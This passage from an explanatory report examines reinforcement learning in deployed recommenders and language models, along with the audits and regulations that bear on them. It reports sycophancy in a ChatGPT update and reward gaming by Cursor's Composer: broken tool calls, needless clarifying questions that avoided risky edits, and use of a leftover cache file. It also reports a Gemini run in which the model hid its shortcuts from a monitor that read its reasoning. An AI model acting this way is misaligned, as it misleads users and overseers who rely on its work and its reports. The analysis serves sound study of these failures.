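YouTube confirmed to the newspaper that it used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was its most successful. It said the purpose was to correct the system's bias towards popular videos. Company officials also denied that recommendations led people to extremes. They said that in internal tests, people who watched an extreme video then received more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share the data.

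### Audits and browsing records

Outside researchers were limited to the data they could collect. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels and found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder ones. The comments don't show what caused this shift. The team also collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019. In that sample, alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

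Ledwich and Zaitsev came to the opposite conclusion about the recommender's overall effect. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), they examined 800 political channels and found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones.

Other teams used sock puppets, automated accounts that watch videos as a certain kind of user might. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that an account trained on partisan videos gets personalized recommendations like a real user's, but that any later drift must come from YouTube because the account has no preferences of its own. The published version of that audit, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found only a small drift. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), as the accounts followed their recommendations, those shown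 to the most right-wing accounts moved from +0.77 to +0.79 and those shown to the most left-wing accounts from −0.75 to −0.79.

Records of real browsing include users' own choices, which sock puppet studies lack. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) counted a visit as a "rabbit hole" only if, among other conditions, the person followed a recommendation to a more extreme channel and subscribed to no channel of that kind. These visits made up 0.01 percent of all video visits but involved 3 percent of participants, so the problem looks much rarer when measured by visits than by people.

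Researchers disagree about what this evidence shows. *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, counts six of seven studies as linking the recommender to extremist content. One of the six found that extremist videos could be within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. That finding doesn't show how many people followed such a path. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) write that no study supports the alarming early claims.

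Hosseinmardi's team also made the best attempt to separate the recommender's influence from the user's own choices. They took real viewing histories from late 2021 and 2022 and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched, while the other three followed recommendations, for example by always taking the top video in the sidebar.

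The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person's viewing. The difference was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second test, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

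Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences. Their experiment is strong evidence that the recommender of early 2023 didn't push people further than they were already going, but it can't show how they developed those preferences. People's real histories include videos that YouTube had recommended, and those recommendations may have shaped what they preferred. The experiment also covers only desktop viewing, and the accounts played several months of videos in two or three days.

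### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments that change what real people see can measure the effects on them. Three recent experiments did this without the platforms' cooperation. The second row covers *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), and the third covers *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). "Degrees" are points on a 0-to-100 scale of how warmly people feel about a party's supporters.

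| Experiment | What changed | People and duration | Attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer, or more, hostile political posts on X | 1,256 people, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party with fewer, 2.5 colder with more | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's own algorithm or a feed in order of time | 4,965 people, seven weeks | More conservative on current issues when the algorithm was switched on, no change when switched off | Higher when switched on |
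| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings meant to improve Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 people, up to six months | Gap between feelings about the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2 and X +0.32 minutes a day |

In earlier experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election, academics had found no such effects. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) recounts that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not make their opinions less polarized. Replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed did not change political attitudes either.

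Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. Among people who had been using X's time-ordered feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They also began following more accounts run by conservative activists, which the algorithm had shown them. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what had influenced them stayed in their feeds. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could miss an effect the algorithm had years earlier.

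This is the closest real-world counterpart to the simulated changes in taste, because the feed altered what people later chose for themselves. However, people had picked their original setting, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. There is also no evidence that X's algorithm promoted activists to make users easier to please, or that it used reinforcement learning. The switch had no significant effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or well-being.

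Piccardi's results weaken the theoretical link between engagement and harm. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. When software moved hostile posts down the page, people saw 91 percent fewer of them and didn't use X measurably less. Their anger and sadness fell by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while they were reading, but the difference was gone by the survey afterwards.

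Stray's experiment had a similar result on X, where people spent slightly more time under the new rankings, but on Facebook they spent less. The rankings changed polarization by only 0.027 standard deviations, and only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. The team expects a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would adapt to it and it would also apply on phones, which the experiment did not cover.

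People also reported slightly but significantly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of this came from two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. The news ranking was also one of the two that reduced polarization most, so a reward based on users' satisfaction could count against a ranking that makes people less hostile.

Content can change people no matter what software selected it. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers gave young adults incentives to follow particular video creators during the 2024 US election campaign. Following progressive creators moved their policy views to the left. If more creators of one kind join a platform, its users' views could shift even if the platform ranks content the same way as before.

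### Did YouTube's changes reduce the harm?

In January 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to show fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that the change cut the time people spent watching such content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeat this figure but could not check it. In June 2019 YouTube banned videos that promote neo-Nazism and white supremacy.

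The claim has some support from people who lost by it. An article reposted by VideoNuze describes Sargent, a maker of flat-earth videos, who had received steady traffic from recommendations for four years. In January 2019 that traffic fell to very little, and other flat-earth creators told him the same had happened to them. A change in viewers' tastes would not easily explain a sudden drop for many creators at once. The drop also implies that recommendations had been bringing these creators much of their new audience until then.

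YouTube was already using REINFORCE by about then, so the fall probably came from the new rule rather than a retreat from reinforcement learning. The later finding that recommendations moderate people's viewing is consistent with the rule having worked. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that a proper test would require recreating YouTube as it was before 2019, which they believe is impossible.

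In Google's live test of a satisfaction reward, users gave fewer dislikes and dismissed fewer recommendations, so they probably saw less that annoyed them. The researchers did not test whether the reward kept people's tastes from changing, which is a different kind of harm. It might not, since someone who has come to enjoy conspiracy videos may give them five stars. Krueger and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback can also improve its score by making people easier to satisfy.

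### How to isolate reinforcement learning

Outsiders see only YouTube's finished page, so they can't tell which of its programs or rules put a video there. Methods other than reinforcement learning can also produce similar effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that a popularity-based ranking was enough to increase consumption of extreme content when it rewarded engagement and adapted to each audience.

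The answer can depend on how exposure is measured. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that when Facebook lowered the priority of posts from organizations' pages in January 2018, the share of political posts in people's feeds changed sharply and stayed changed, but the number of political posts barely moved.

Hosseinmardi's study comes closest to separating the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices, and Gauthier's experiment comes closest to showing a lasting change in people. Only the companies have compared the same recommender with and without reinforcement learning. YouTube did so before it launched REINFORCE, but the published results cover viewing, not what people came to like or believe.

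A better test would use two versions of one recommender, with the same videos and content rules. One would train on rewards from later viewing and the other only on the immediate response. YouTube would randomly assign people to the two versions for several months, then give everyone the same recommendations for a few weeks. If the groups still chose different videos then, the longer-term reward would have changed their habits. Surveys before and after would show whether their views had also changed, and whether they welcomed the changes.

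The company would need to release records of everything it recommended, including the recommendations people ignored, and report results separately for unusual viewers. Only about 1 percent of the viewing histories in Hosseinmardi's sample were mainly far-right, so serious harm to that group would barely change an average. The test should also include new accounts, because long-standing users may have changed before it begins.

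## What went wrong when language models were trained on users' reactions?

The best-documented failure is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and the updated model flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions until the company withdrew it days later. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a programming assistant on users' responses, and the assistant learned to issue broken commands and avoid risky edits. Meta's advertising model produced repetitive text when it was trained for too long, but its developers noticed during training.

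### How training scores an answer

The policy here is the language model, and its action is the text it writes. In each round, the model answers a set of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and the optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores can also come from automatic tests or directly from users, and each of the three sources has its own typical weakness.

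| Source of the score | Example | How a bad answer can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge (reward model) | A network predicts which of two answers people would prefer | The answer exploits the network's errors |
| Automatic test | Software runs the code that the model wrote | The code passes by a route the test's designers did not intend |
| Users' reactions | Thumbs-up, clicks, keeping the suggested code | The answer pleases the user without helping |

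Companies often combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind its own: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The chosen signals and their weights determine how the finished model behaves.

### The update that flattered users

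GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial on its own, but together they made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions.

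OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published how it weighted the reward signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan, and the model can either point out the risks or praise the plan.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
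| User-rating score | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with 20% of the weight on ratings | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on ratings | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer ranks first once ratings have more than a third of the weight. If two changes each add 20 percentage points to that weight, neither affects the ranking when tested alone, but together they reverse it.

The exact cause is still uncertain. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it said several changes may have contributed, including the thumbs ratings. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

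### Which check could have caught it?

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None specifically measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
| Live experiment on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Relied on ratings, preferences and usage |
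| Experts trying out the model | Some felt it was "slightly off" | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

The live experiment was a weak check because its measures included thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should score well on that measure. Google's satisfaction experiment provided better evidence because the satisfaction network had not used likes or dismissals.

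The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions should outweigh favorable metrics. It launched the model because users in the experiment had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A dedicated test would probably have been more reliable than an expert's impression. For example, testers could give the model bad plans from users who are obviously proud of them and count how often it approves. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody had turned the rule into a test that could stop a launch.

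A longer experiment might also have helped, since OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the problem became clear within two days of the full release, so the choice of measures probably mattered more than the experiment's length. The full release also reached far more people, who could complain in their own words.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

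OpenAI then changed its launch process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the live experiment looked good. It also planned an opt-in early trial, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These commitments directly address the decision that went wrong. The company also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure it.

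OpenAI wrote both accounts. It was unusually frank about the launch decision, but it didn't disclose the size of the improvement in the live experiment or how many testers had doubts, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning was.

### When Cursor's autocomplete should stay silent

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so it also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

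Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

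The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting enough reactions for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model that Cursor made its default in September 2025 showed 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), so programmers would have rejected nearly all of the suggestions that disappeared.

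Jackson and colleagues report no specification gaming in Tab. But acceptance is only a proxy for useful code, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or overlook a bug in it.

### How Cursor's programming assistant avoided bad scores

Composer is a Cursor model that carries out larger programming tasks, using tools to read files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described how it was also trained on users' responses. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests had checked that it was not significantly worse than the last.

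In a live experiment, edits by Composer 1.5 remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit remains is a better measure of its quality than whether the user accepts it, but an edit with a hidden security flaw can also remain for years.

Cursor found two cases of specification gaming in this live training. In the first, the model learned to make broken tool calls, which are commands with an invalid format, on hard tasks. This happened because the training software discarded any example that contained one. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five, and success scores +1 and failure −1. The average score is −0.6, so training makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely. A broken call gets no score, so training doesn't discourage it, and it becomes more common as valid attempts decline. Cursor fixed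 this by scoring broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer began asking users to clarify their requests when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but under this reward a risky edit was never a better choice than another question. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, though it doesn't explain how.

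A score of zero for doing nothing suits Tab, because the model should stay silent when a suggestion would probably be wrong. In Composer, the same score let the model avoid work the user had asked for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want to get things done and will react badly when it happens, which alerts developers to the problem. This is plausible when users can see the failure, as with a broken command, but less convincing when they enjoy it, as with GPT-4o's flattery, or can't detect it. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want.

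Frequent updates let engineers repair a faulty reward and release a better model the same day, but they leave people little time to try out each version. Cursor describes a release process that relies on automatic tests, and doesn't mention the kind of expert testing that raised doubts at OpenAI.

Automatic tests have loopholes too. For a later version, Cursor deleted features from existing programs, asked the model to rebuild them and rewarded it for passing the programs' tests. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the description of a deleted function. In another task, it reconstructed an outside company's software interface from compiled code. Cursor found these workarounds with AI-based monitoring tools. They happened in training exercises that did not involve live users.

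### Meta's reward for clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites the text of their ads. Its first versions imitated selected examples. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe a successor called AdLlama in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it to write text that people would click on.

Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience. This gave Meta about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text. From these pairs, a reward model learned to give each text a score $r$, such that

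$$P(\text{text 1 gets the higher click rate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

When two texts' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring text has a predicted 73 percent chance of being the better one. On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text only about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many pairs probably had nearly equal click rates, which would make the winner hard to predict.

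AdLlama's training maximized

$$r - \beta \times \text{drift} - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

where drift measures how far the model had moved from its starting version. The developers added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

Even with both penalties, the reward model's score kept rising after the text had begun to get worse, with some of it becoming irrelevant or repetitive. The developers compared versions from different stages of training and chose one from before the decline. For the comparison, they used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data. The second model was less likely to share the first one's errors, but it also predicted only clicks, so people had to judge whether the text made sense.

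For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the best imitation model. After adjusting for advertisers' earlier results and other characteristics, the click rate was 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama, a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 13 percent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Without the adjustment, the difference between the two groups was about 13 percent.

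Advertisers also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra versions may also explain part of the increase in clicks, since Meta's delivery system favours the best-performing versions and had more to choose from.

The main analysis covered clicks, views, ads and versions of ads. It left out purchases, which the developers say are the real goal but too rare to give a clear signal. It also did not measure whether the new text was accurate or whether Facebook's users were better off. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so they could reject false claims about their products. But an advertiser benefits from exaggeration that brings in customers, so this approval protects the advertiser better than it protects the people who see the ad. The developers say a later version should balance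 clicks against creativity, obedience to the advertiser's instructions and variety among ads.

### When training scores the model's reasoning

Training can also do harm by scoring the wrong part of a model's output. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model took a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The report analyses a small training run in which the score depended partly on the model's written reasoning.

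Under such a score, a model can keep shortcuts out of its reasoning by solving the problem properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Google's analysis found more of the second:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

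Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by 26 percent, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did. The number mentioned in its reasoning would then have fallen from 89 to about 80, while the number not mentioned grew from 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run that didn't score the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that scoring the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them, though the run was small and Google did not use it for any production model. Scoring only the solution can still miss a well-hidden shortcut, but it doesn't directly reward the model for leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

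## What records and rules apply to a deployed optimizer?

The EU's two main laws in this area don't make a company publish the reward its optimizer maximizes. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to describe their recommenders and assess the risks. From December 2027, the AI Act will require human oversight of some software that protects infrastructure. In the United States, trials and settlements have dealt mainly with the features of social media apps. Researchers have proposed a fuller record, called a Reward Report, but it is voluntary.

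### What goes into a Reward Report

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that developers write down what a system optimizes and keep the document up to date for as long as the system runs. Besides the reward itself, they would record:

- why they chose its measures and how they set the weights
- which other measures they monitor, and why those aren't in the reward
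- known cases of specification gaming in the same field
- how users can contest a decision
- how well the tests before launch predict behaviour afterwards
- what would trigger an early review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold

A Reward Report ends with a changelog, where developers explain each update and what they learned from the running system. For example, an entry for Cursor's programming assistant could explain why broken commands now count as failures. Cursor chose to publish that change, but with a Reward Report such entries would be routine.

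An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the Reward Report as a document written before launch. Gilbert and colleagues added the continuing updates because important effects may appear only once people use a system.

They distinguish three kinds of feedback. The examples here are for a video recommender.

| Feedback | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A fixed policy responds to new observations | Someone watches a cooking video, so the next suggestion is another one |
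| Behavioural | Results change the policy | Many people watch cooking videos, so the next round of training promotes them more |
| Exogenous | The world around the system changes in response to it | Creators notice and make more cooking videos |

Developers usually document a trained model with a model card, which describes one version and its test results. Testers can examine control feedback before launch because the policy is fixed. Behavioural feedback produces a new policy, so the card goes out of date. Exogenous feedback can change the results even if the model stays the same. Developers could issue a new card for every version, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that this wouldn't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it or what evidence would change their minds.

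### The report on BlenderBot 3

Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022. Users could flag replies that were biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta planned to use this feedback to improve later versions. The example raises questions that the model card alone would not answer, such as how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation.

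It also asks which measures Meta uses to judge performance, such as the length of conversations or the ratio of negative to positive feedback. The choice matters because a long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or still hasn't got an answer.

BlenderBot 3 was an easy case for a Reward Report, since Meta had already shared its language model with researchers and the designers cooperated. The other three example reports cover a game-playing program, a film recommender and traffic control. No company appears to publish Reward Reports routinely for its commercial products. OpenAI's two accounts of the flattering ChatGPT update contain some of the same information, but OpenAI wrote them after the failure and left out the weights.

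Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details private. If a video platform published its exact reward, content farms could design videos to score well on it. But the risk of gaming is a weaker reason to withhold the changelog or the name of the person who can stop the system.

### When the AI Act requires a stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant in Japan, operators were unsure of their authority and phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI.

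Few of the plant controllers that companies have described would clearly fall under Article 14. The Act lists infrastructure control as high-risk only where the AI is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introduction, a safety component protects the infrastructure or people but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. The examples given there are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

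An optimizer that saves energy in a data centre is therefore probably not on the list, even though its mistakes could overheat the servers. The local check that can reject Google's cooling instructions has a safety purpose, but if it only compares settings with fixed limits, it is ordinary software rather than AI. Cooling a shopping centre isn't on the list either.

The Act requires something close to a Reward Report for systems that qualify. The developer's technical documentation must cover what the system is designed to optimize for, the main design choices and assumptions, and relevant changes over the system's life. Authorities can demand this documentation, but the public has no right to see it. The Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

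The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025), partly to give companies time to get the technical standards that would help them comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives its number as Regulation 2026/1744. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

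### What the Digital Services Act reveals about a recommender

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies whether or not a recommender uses reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties cover "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | Who must comply | What outsiders get | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the main ranking parameters (Article 27) | Online platforms, except small companies | The most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance | The reward formula, exact weights and training method |
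| Assess and reduce serious risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large platforms | A published report | Confidential details and most of the underlying tests |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit (Article 37) | Very large platforms | A published audit report | Confidential details and the records the auditor examined |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Very large platforms | A second feed to compare with the first | How the platform trains the personalized feed |

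An accurate list of parameters can omit the most important fact about a reward, such as the period it covers. Suppose a platform discloses that it ranks videos mainly by expected viewing time. That description fits both a recommender that counts only the next video and one that counts the whole evening. In the earlier example of gardening and celebrity feuds, only a recommender that gave enough weight to later views earned more reward by changing the viewer's tastes.

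The feed without profiling is useful for research, but it removes all personalization at once, so researchers can't isolate the effect of one term in the reward by comparing it with the personalized feed.

Risk reports could fill some of these gaps. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's report for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that repeated videos on one theme can harm people even if each video follows the platform's rules. Its main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending too many similar videos in a row. This is an action constraint, but TikTok doesn't disclose how many similar videos it allows.

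TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. These ratings cover a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use, so they don't show how TikTok rated repetition alone. TikTok based the lower rating partly on the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so removals can't show whether it works.

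### The EU's findings against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the DSA. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender among the causes. In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, and NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reported that Meta could be fined billions of euros.

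On 6 November, the Commission issued a further finding about TikTok's recommender itself. Martin (2026) reports, in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that officials called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time.

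All these findings are preliminary. TikTok can contest the latest one, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue. There is no public evidence that the feeds at issue were trained with reinforcement learning, although Meta has used it for notifications and advertising.

The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. That is plausible for testing whether a button works, since an investigator can press it and watch how the feed responds. It is harder to find out from the feed alone which part of a reward caused the repetition, or whether a new reward would stop it. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes its results harder for other researchers to check.

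Outside researchers need their own access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to TikTok's data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA*.

### A proposed limit on the reward itself

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from choosing children's recommendations solely by engagement. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Unlike the existing disclosure duties, it would restrict what a company may optimize. The Act needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

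Much would depend on how regulators interpret "solely". In this invented example, a platform scores two videos on expected engagement and on how well they match a child's request.

| | Engagement | Match with request | Total with 1% of the weight on requests | Total with 20% of the weight on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.893 | 0.76 |
| Video B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.801 | 0.82 |

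If requests have 1 percent of the weight, the platform no longer relies solely on engagement, but the ranking stays the same. Video B ranks first only when requests have more than 12.5 percent of the weight. To enforce more than nominal compliance with the rule, a regulator would need to see the weights or test how strongly the feed responds to requests.

The proposal would also ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the proposal would make some of the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors binding.

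### Trials and settlements in the United States

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay \$6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. Meta's share was 70 percent. The verdict was the first in which a US jury found major social media companies liable for addictive design, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A judge refused to overturn it in June, and Meta appealed in July.

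*Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the jury found the companies negligent in how they designed their platforms, and that the suit also accused them of failing to warn users about the risks. YouTube has used reinforcement learning in its recommender, but the verdict doesn't establish that this harmed the plaintiff, because jurors could reach it without deciding what any recommender maximized. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay \$375 million, but that case was about protecting children from predators.

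In August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to \$17.1 billion, while denying the allegations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Part of the payment depends on whether TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. Meta agreed to daily time limits for teenagers and to a block between midnight and 6 am that only a parent can lift. According to the California Attorney General, users under 18 will also have the option of a feed without personalization. An independent auditor will monitor compliance, according to Scientific American.

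Software can enforce a time limit regardless of what the recommender is trained to do, so teenagers who keep the personalized feed could still see videos chosen for engagement until their time runs out. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes this criticism and argues that Meta's advertising business is meant to work by holding young people's attention. In October Meta also settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, so the jury in that trial gave no verdict on her claims against the company.

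One internal document about a safeguard did become public. Martin describes a TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which said the company withheld from about 10 percent of its users, as a control group, changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. But it reveals who went without a safeguard while the company measured its effect, a choice that a published risk rating can hide.

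### Optimizers outside these rules

YouTube's video encoder, Google's chip placer and compiler, and Amazon's ordering policy don't recommend content and aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Google and Amazon can change their rewards without telling anyone. There is a reasonable case for allowing this with a chip placer, because a poor layout mostly hurts the company itself. The case is weaker for an encoder, because viewers are the ones who see the blurred slides.

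The AI Act's treatment of ride-matching is less clear. Its high-risk list includes software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Lyft's published score uses the value of a place and time to an average driver, so a similar system in Europe might fall outside that category. A system that also scored drivers on their past cancellations would be more likely to count as high-risk, and its developer would then have to document for the authorities what it optimizes.
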